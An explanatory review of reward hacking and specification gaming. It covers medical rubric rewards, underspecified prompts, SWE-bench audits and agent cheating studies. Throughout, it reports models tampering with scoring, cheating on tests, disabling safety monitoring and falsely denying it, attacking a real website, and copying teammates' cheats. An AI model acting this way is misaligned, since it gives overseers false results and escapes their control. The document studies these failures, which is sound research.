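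METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it tried to game the tasks in roughly 1% of all attempts, according to a summary by OpenAI (2025). On one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR concluded that models that game its tests are aware that the cheating goes against what users intend, and do it anyway.

Suppose someone writing such a task left out "don't tamper with the scoring" because any reader would know that. The writer judged the reader's knowledge correctly but mistakenly expected the model to act on it. None of the research on teachers, surgeons and manual writers covers this mistake, because those studies measure how well people judge what a reader knows or needs, and mostly assume that a reader who understands the instructions will try to follow them.

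If a model games a task because of an ordinary omission, adding the missing sentence should help. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compares five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in four scenarios, three of them adapted from earlier tests by the research groups METR and Palisade. The o3 model gamed its tasks by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 did it less than Claude 3.7. Another language model judged the results, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. But if models given the same scenarios behave very differently, the wording of the task can't be the whole explanation.

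The rate of tampering still varied by task. o3 tampered in about 21% of its attempts at the code-speed task, compared with 1% of all its attempts. Tampering requires an opportunity as well as a tendency to take it, and a designer provides the opportunity by leaving the scoring within the model's reach. The designer may have done so because of an oversight, a technical constraint or a blind spot about what a test-taker might do, but METR's short account doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

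Newer models have the same problem. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* mentions one Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after a programmer had told it not to cheat. METR drew its incidents from public reports, companies' private reports and its own tests, so its report is also a collection of notable cases, but it does show that the behaviour isn't limited to one model from 2025.

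How much these cases count against the blind-spot claim depends on what "aware" means. If a model's reasoning includes the user's likely objection before the model acts, the knowledge was available at the time. If the objection appears only when someone asks later, it may reflect hindsight, as it can in people. METR detected and catalogued the cheating partly by monitoring the models' reasoning, which is better evidence than asking afterwards.

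Omissions could still help explain where the habit comes from. If developers' training tests have gaps, a model can earn reward by exploiting them, and it may carry the habit to tasks whose instructions omit nothing important. But a model would also learn the habit from software bugs and bad measures in training, so finding it in a finished model is little help in working out what the test writers left unstated.

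The effect of adding a missing rule also depends on where it is added. In the program-repair experiments, the researchers eventually stopped the exploits by changing the score or blocking certain behaviours, so that a program gained nothing by breaking the rule. A rule in a prompt only gives the model information, which o3 apparently already had. METR put the rule into the score when it counted o3's successful hacks as zero in its results. A developer who wanted to do the same in training would first have to detect the hacks.

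## Where do rubrics fail when a model is trained against them?

A rubric can put dozens of rules into the score, so a model loses points for breaking one if the verifier detects it. Three studies from 2026 trained models against largely the same medical rubrics, and in each study the training score rose while other measures of quality fell. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this partly to requirements missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it mainly to the way developers add up the points. These studies can show what a gap in a rubric does during training, but not whether human experts would have left the same gap, because language models wrote the rubrics.

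### From checklist to training signal

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which each training question has its own rubric. The model writes 16 answers to the question, and the verifier marks each one against the rubric. An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This is the travel-advice formula without negative weights, for rubrics that make the absence of a fault a criterion to meet, as in "contains no medically incorrect statements".

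A training algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. It makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average and less likely to write answers like those that scored below. A criterion therefore affects training only when some of the 16 answers meet it and others don't. If all 16 contain a false statement, the criterion against false statements lowers every reward equally and has no effect on what the model learns from that question.

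Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and the avoidance of known pitfalls at 0.9. Having the verifier read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10 worked better overall than the weighted sum. Using the same generic criteria for every question, such as "response is concise", did worse, because these missed what particular questions required.

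The medical rubrics in all three 2026 studies come from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro draft criteria while looking at a sample answer, and a model merges the drafts. A model then studies two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles unusual inputs. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria. This method probably favours criteria about what an answer should contain, because it is easy to overlook a fault that neither of the two good answers has. Some surgeons may have left out polyps for a similar reason, if the patient in front of them had none.

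### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the cheap verifier GPT-4o-mini and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit, by weight, were rejected by all three models on their reference panel.

| | Medical questions | Science questions |
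|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Cheap verifier, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Stronger verifier, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker verifier was therefore false. The damage also showed on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weaker verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the stronger verifier finished at 0.316.

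Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these mistaken credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered roughly the right topic but didn't make the precise claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the cheaper one made about seven times as many mistakes. Crediting unstated content resembles the way writers fill in a missing step from memory when they reread their own instructions.

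Splitting criteria into smaller parts would prevent some of these mistakes but could cause others. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which describes rubrics written by experts, recommends making each part as small as it can be while still meaning something. If the parts are too small, a confidently wrong answer can earn partial credit.

A model can also learn to write things that the verifier scores highly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that, after training, a model ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and in 56 of these it claimed to have followed the instructions. Before training, it ended 10 answers this way and claimed compliance once. The trained model also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters. A looser scoring method, which also tried each answer without its first line, last line or bold type, recovered 12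 points of accuracy, so the additions caused many of the failures. An instruction about capital letters applies to a closing note as well, so these failures did not come from an omission in the rubric.

### When the verifier is right and the answer is worse

A better verifier can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the rubric. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger verifier with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without, and also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubric. In the paired judgments, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

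| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, with models adding filler to satisfy completeness criteria.

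The judges without the rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. The instructions also named the first five qualities in the table. Judges without those instructions might have scored the trained model higher.

The drop in factual correctness is also hard to interpret, because the scale counted errors regardless of length, giving any answer with five or more false claims a score of 1. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. That's still bad for a patient, who could act on any of the false ones.

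Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can earn those points with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor, which may be why the safety rating didn't improve.

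These are correlations from one training run for each combination of subject and verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the explanation by adding criteria against specific faults or changing the weights, but they didn't run those tests.

### Is this silence about the obvious?

If people leave out prohibitions that no competent person would break, their rubrics should contain little about padding, irrelevance and false statements. The medical rubrics do contain little about these, but a language model wrote all of them, so they aren't evidence of an expert blind spot. A model could have picked up the habit from human writing, where authors rarely say that an answer should be true, but none of these studies tested that.

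The rubrics did give some weight to criteria that required the verifier to check whether statements were true, but only 3.6%. This is closer to the driving rewards that penalised crashes too lightly than to a designer forgetting about crashes. Even HealthBench's physicians gave absence-based criteria only 22.5% of the weight.

The imbalance may also just reflect that a good answer needs a limited number of facts, while a rubric could prohibit endless things. This only partly excuses it, because one broad criterion such as "contains nothing the user doesn't need" would cover many bad answers, though the verifier may not be able to apply it well.

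Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that the untrained model could already meet most of the rubric's criteria once it knew what they were. The panel scored its answers to medical questions at 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the cheap verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

A rubric can also miss what the user meant. In an example from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a user asks to "improve my Spanish", and a rubric that takes the words literally rewards lists of beginner vocabulary even when the context calls for something else. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also recognizes this problem and treats rubrics for users' unstated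 expectations as a separate type.

### The same criteria, added up differently

The rival explanation starts from the fact that when a rubric adds up points, an answer can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, saying that the pain began after a car accident earns 8, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earns 7. An answer that meets the last two criteria but leaves out the warning signs therefore scores 5 points more than one that meets only the first. The patient already knows about the car accident, but may not know which symptoms mean they should go to hospital.

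Training makes this worse because some points are much easier to earn than others. Working out whether someone needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while naming another possible injury takes almost no reasoning. If both earn similar points, the easiest way to raise the reward is to name more injuries.

The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, which is within the roughly one-point change from paraphrasing an answer. A model could therefore drop the advice, name an extra item and still earn a higher reward.

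When Qwen3-4B was trained against rubrics, its coverage score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, much like the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer suits the user, such as whether it makes an emergency referral clear.

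One test question was "My baby has a fever." The right advice depends on facts the parent hasn't given, such as the baby's age and other symptoms. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion required suitable urgency without alarm, and a referral that the parent wouldn't miss in a long or indirect answer. The other required the model either to find out the missing facts or to explain what to do in each likely situation. Extra information doesn't earn points on either criterion, but it had nearly always raised the reward in training. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward on medical questions by an average of 22.7 points.

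To separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of how they were scored, the researchers kept the wording and sorted the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has four criteria worth 10 points each. An answer that meets three of them would earn 30 points if the scores were summed, but it earns nothing under grouping until it meets the fourth, which brings all 40. A model therefore can't earn points for a group's easy criteria while skipping the hard ones.

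The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains. The table shows averages from three training runs for each method, except the untrained model.

| Method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
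| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping alone, with every criterion worded the same, recovered about a third of the lost points (8.9 of 28.1). This is good evidence that adding up the criteria scores causes some of the loss. Shorter answers and revised weights barely helped, although the new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and gave no points for formatting or duplicates. Even at triple weight, a critical criterion is only a small part of a 233-point rubric, so an answer can miss it and make up the points elsewhere.

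But the table also suggests that something was missing from the rubric, because adding a criterion helped more than it should have if the sum were the only problem. The added criterion covered whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping, and adding it to ProRubric recovered another 6.3.

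The comparison makes the added criterion look better than it is, because the criterion tests nearly the same thing as the appropriateness test and carried as much weight as an average group. The training verifier also applied the criterion crudely. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers, 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, and only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore mainly discouraged additions and did little to make the model keep its most important advice.

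The effect of using a single score for the whole rubric is hard to interpret for a similar reason. This changes how the score is calculated, but it also lets the verifier consider faults that no criterion mentions, so some of the benefit could come from the verifier filling gaps in the rubric.

Appropriateness fell under every judge. The drop was 28.1 points under the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 8.2 under a judge from the same family as the training verifier. The larger figure is more believable because DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's measure), though no doctor read these models' answers for the study.

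The pattern also changes outside medicine. On a common set of four general criteria, models trained on weighted sums lost 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered little in science, where the criteria require things like derivations that a model can't fake by naming a term. Judges comparing whole science answers disagreed on whether training had made them worse. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in about 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in about 90%.

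The same medical data did no such harm when the researchers instead trained a model to imitate RubricHub answers, each with the highest rubric score of six. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those answers came from other models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that mild selection by an incomplete score is safer than maximizing it.

Other researchers have also replaced the plain sum of criterion scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps how criteria depend on each other, so that an answer gets less credit for a later step when it has missed an earlier one. Both methods need a person or model to identify which criteria are essential or come first, and a rubric's author can get this wrong even when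 the list of criteria is complete.

### What the failure clauses add

Grouping can enforce only the criteria that the rubric already contains. None of the medical criteria forbade a needless high-risk test, so recommending one raised the reward by 0.3 points under the weighted sum. Recommending one lowered the reward by 1.4 points with grouping, and by 5.8 with ProRubric's rewritten groups and failure clauses. The clauses helped by covering an error that the criteria did not.

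In the car accident example, the group about recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points. An answer loses all 59 if it leaves out the advice to get urgent medical care or presents the situation as non-urgent. Under the original sum, it would have lost only the points for the criteria that mentioned the mistake.

Removing the clauses had a modest effect on the trained model, lowering average appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. Scores fell in all three training runs, by 4.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers found the clauses by searching for particular phrases and may have missed some, in which case the test understates the clauses' effect.

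DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the clauses after reading each question and its existing rubric, but not the physicians' test criteria. It was instructed to state what a good answer achieves and what would make an answer fail. So a language model could state prohibitions missing from the rubric when asked about failure, much as the surgeons stated more when an interviewer questioned them. But different models had written the original rubrics, so this doesn't show that those models could have stated the missing rules.

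Asking for failures can also produce rules that are too strict. The emergency clause for the car accident also fails any answer that doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking. That advice may be sensible before possible surgery, but an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital without mentioning food loses the same 59 points as one that calls the injury minor, even though the first answer seems much better.

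*CARE* (2026) uses an even harsher rule. It adds criteria against particular ways of gaming the rubric, and an answer that breaks any of them gets zero reward. This removes the incentive to use those tricks, as long as the verifier detects them. However, a single mistaken verdict can also reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that deleting half a rubric during training can help, which suggests that not every missing criterion does serious damage. At each training step, they removed a new random share of the criteria for each question but always kept at least three. They graded all 16 answers to a question on the same shortened rubric so that the rewards were still comparable.

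GPT-4o-mini was the verifier during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge on separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training verifier's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the same model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

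| | Medical peak | Medical late score | Science peak | Science late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but slowed the decline afterwards. Yang and colleagues think dropout stops the model from relying on tricks. For example, opening every answer with a tidy summary might satisfy "well-organized" on every question, but it is rewarded only when that criterion is selected.

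The arithmetic shows which answers dropout affects most. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being absent, the variance that dropout adds to an answer's lead over the group average is

*f*(1 − *f*) × (sum of the squared contributions of the criteria).

Suppose two answers are both 10 points ahead, one because of a single 10-point criterion and the other because of ten 1-point criteria. When *f* is one half, the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and about 1.6 for the second. So the signal is much noisier when an answer's lead comes from one large criterion than when it comes from many small ones. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

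The experiment suggests that random gaps are fairly harmless. The 600 steps covered the training questions about 1.3 times, so roughly 70% of the questions came up once and 30% twice. With half the criteria absent each time, about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 43% of the criteria never counted. The model still did better than with the full rubric. Many criteria resemble criteria for other questions, so the model could learn a requirement missing from one rubric from another. This agrees with the finding in *Checking the Checkers* that incomplete rubrics "degrade gracefully".

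A blind spot would leave the same gap in every rubric an author writes. If the author never thinks to penalise padding, for example, the model can't learn that penalty from another question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also concerns attributes that the reward never includes. The harm may therefore depend less on how many criteria are missing than on whether the same ones are missing each time.

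Repeated criteria matter for a similar reason. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, and each version is dropped independently with a probability of one half, all three are dropped only one time in eight. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, the stronger judge's scores improved further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the 16 answers differed most did worse than using the full rubric, with a late medical score of 27.0%.

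Each setting was run only once, so the small medical differences could be partly luck. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. The cheap verifier also made many mistakes, so dropout may have helped mainly by making those mistakes harder to exploit. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropout also can't supply a criterion missing from all the rubrics, because it only selects from the criteria already written.

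## What happens when a prompt leaves out what its author took for granted?

A trained model may use what it has learned to fill a gap in a prompt, so an omission does harm only when the model fails to fill it. How often this happens depends on the model and on the kind of requirement left out.

### Requirements that a model can guess

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill gaps in a prompt. In one example, a developer's prompt for a travel adviser asks for a friendly tone, forbids bookings and tells the model to clarify vague preferences, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. A user who asks about a week-long trip to China in July may hear about both, one or neither.

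The researchers chose three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 requirements. Some came from existing prompts, and GPT-4o generated others, based either on failures it predicted or on mistakes smaller models had made. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. Each test prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. Scripts and language models then checked the answers. In a sample, the language models' verdicts matched human verdicts 95.6% of the time.

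The table shows the share of unstated requirements that three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met in at least 98% of answers.

| Type of omitted requirement | Almost always met |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because companies train them to do what nearly all users want, such as starting with a summary. A default like this can't cover weather warnings, because whether somebody needs one depends on where and when they are travelling.

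Developers seem to write a lot of instructions for things the model would do anyway, much like the experts who underestimated how many computer terms laypeople knew. But some of the prompts could date from earlier models that needed the instructions, and a line that is redundant now may become useful when the model changes.

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 to see how much such changes matter. Performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. It dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to write answers that were easy to skim. A developer who tested a prompt in May would have had no reason to ask for this, so the prompt's failure in August is little evidence of what the developer overlooked.

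Stating every requirement causes a different problem, because models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt contains many. The models met 98.7% of requirements on average when a prompt contained only one. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also met many others less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%. On average, adding requirements still did less harm than leaving one out, which lowered performance on it by 22.6%. But stating something that the model already does lengthens the prompt without any benefit. When a program searched for the best set of requirements to state, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. An author with no blind spots who stated every requirement could therefore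 get worse answers than one who left out the right ones.

### Conditions that neither side mentions

The result for conditional requirements resembles the surgeons' omission of most of their decisions. If people who write prompts also leave out conditional requirements more often than others, they most often omit the requirements that models are worst at guessing. As an invented example, suppose prompt writers omit 70% of conditional requirements and 50% of the others, and the model reliably guesses 23% of the omitted conditional requirements and 45% of the other omitted ones. Then 54% of the conditional requirements (0.7 × 0.77) are both missing from the prompt and not reliably met, compared with 28% of the others (0.5 × 0.55).

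But the match is only suggestive. Yang and colleagues themselves removed the requirements, in rotation, so their experiment measures how models fill in missing requirements, not which ones authors forget. They also didn't study developers at work. The two kinds of omission may have little in common. A surgeon may struggle to put into words how hard to push, while anyone can write "warn about the weather" once they think of it. Authors and models might both neglect conditions simply because they default to typical cases, which would have nothing to do with expertise.

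The models in this study are also old, from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest, o3-mini, guessed about a fifth more of the omitted requirements than Llama 3.3 did, so current models would probably do better still.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is a newer test of a related skill, noticing what kind of problem a task contains when the prompt gives no hint. Its 223 tasks come from areas such as contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy and fraud analysis. In one, the model has to draft a performance plan for an employee who turns out to be a protected whistleblower. An experienced manager would see at once that this changes the whole task, but the prompt doesn't point this out. An answer that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

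The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of the tasks. Models that scored zero still met about half of the less important criteria, so their answers could look thorough while missing what mattered most. The same models could explain the relevant ideas correctly when asked directly, but didn't recognize that those ideas applied to the task. A conditional requirement also depends on the model recognizing when it applies.

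Maloo deliberately chose situations in which the obvious approach is wrong, so the 27.9% isn't an estimate of how often models fill gaps in ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 is also no longer Anthropic's best model. The differences between models may be more informative. Among the eight best, 44 tasks were each solved by only one model, so a prompt with enough information for one model can have too little for another.

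### Tests that contain what only the maintainers knew

In software tasks, a model may have to guess an unstated requirement in order to pass. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see.

The tests in SWE-bench can depend on things that a project's maintainers knew but the user's report left out. After a user reports a problem, the maintainers discuss it, settle on a solution, and write tests to check that solution. SWE-bench gives the model the report and grades its code with those tests, but leaves out the discussion.

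OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the software ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the setting and warn anyone who used it, and they worked out the wording of the warning in their discussion. The test requires that exact wording, so even a model that guessed a warning was needed would almost certainly fail.

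OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of these tasks, with three people reviewing each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. These figures are probably too high, because one serious objection was enough to flag a task. If each reviewer independently objected to 15% of the descriptions, about 39% (1 − 0.85³) would receive at least one objection.

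OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of these tasks, which the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

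All of those 82 or so tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024 who were looking for exactly these faults. The reviewers could see the tests as well as the descriptions, so they may have filled in a missing requirement without noticing, as authors do when they reread their own instructions. The second audit had more reviewers per task and started from tasks that a capable model kept failing. Starting from those failures is similar to using transcripts of confused readers, which helped Schriver's students find omissions.

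Models sometimes pass these tests by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new option called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The model couldn't fill such a gap from memory in a private project whose history it had never seen. An incomplete prompt can therefore appear complete when it is tested on a model that has already seen the solution.

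OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher flagged 200 tasks, while experienced engineers flagged 249. Some prompts omit requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, even from the surrounding code. In the earlier audit, OpenAI called this fault "wide" tests, because the tests covered more than the description, but it now uses the term "underspecified prompt". Both terms describe the same mismatch, and changing either the prompt or the tests could fix it.

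Most of these faults probably have a cause other than expert blind spots. The person who reported the scikit-learn problem couldn't have mentioned a warning that nobody had written yet, and the developers who wrote it had explained it to the people who needed to know. The problem arose because somebody reused the report and the tests for a reader who had missed that discussion. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers reused a racing game's score to train an agent that, unlike a human player, had no other reason to finish the race. Nor did an expert take anything for granted when developers fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy at once and the benchmark included only one of the three reports. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

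Most of these faults also cause the opposite of specification gaming, because a model does what the description asks and still fails. But some SWE-Bench Pro tasks have the more familiar fault of tests that let an incomplete fix pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, OpenAI's engineers most often chose this fault, "low-coverage tests", as the main one. The figure from the automated review was 4.1%.

### Agents that treat silence as permission

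When a model acts as an agent, using software and websites by itself, a gap in its instructions can lead it to do something nobody wanted. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia is one example. ABC News reported two more in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

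An employee with the same instructions would presumably know to leave the monitoring alone without being told. But one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, and a gap in the instructions doesn't easily explain that. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. In most of the cases that Anthropic reported the same month, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so a missing instruction is a poor explanation for those cases too.

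Sometimes the instructions are wrong rather than incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. As with the racing boat, someone needed to check the assumption as well as state it.

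Collections of incidents can't show how often omissions from prompts are to blame. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent's actions clearly went against the user's intention, a requirement that probably excludes many honest misunderstandings. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers more everyday problems, with 3,607 user reports. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking. If "overeagerness" mostly means doing more than anyone asked, missing limits in the instructions could explain many of these reports. But nobody has verified them, and a user whose agent has just deleted something may remember the instructions as clearer than they were.

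A more direct test is to add the missing rule and see whether the behaviour stops. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) did this with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity challenges, each of which involved breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. With the original prompt, many models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Kouremetis then told them to solve the challenge legitimately and not look up the answer, and in a third, harsher prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

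With the harshest prompt, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Models that ignored their instructions wouldn't have changed so much, so what the original prompt left out probably contributed to the cheating. But the threat of failure may also have reduced cheating, because it gave the models a reason to obey as well as information. Eight models still cheated on challenges they passed. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure, so the rules partly redirected it.

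Four models cheated more often when warned. This could be chance, because each model apparently tried each challenge only once with each prompt (22 × 23 × 3 gives the 1,518 recorded attempts).

The problem also occurs outside cybersecurity. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic stopped relying on instructions alone. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier could stop an escape even if the prompt's author had forgotten to forbid one.

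### The same instructions, different readers

Agents can also fill a gap in a prompt by copying other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Vaid told the agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A human programmer would probably assume that the software also had to work, but 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

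Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new problems. On new problems where no earlier work was shown, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Somebody who checked only the new task's instructions for omissions would miss this influence.

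The model itself makes an even bigger difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI security, reports how often 20 models cheated in the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the range of results, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
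| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

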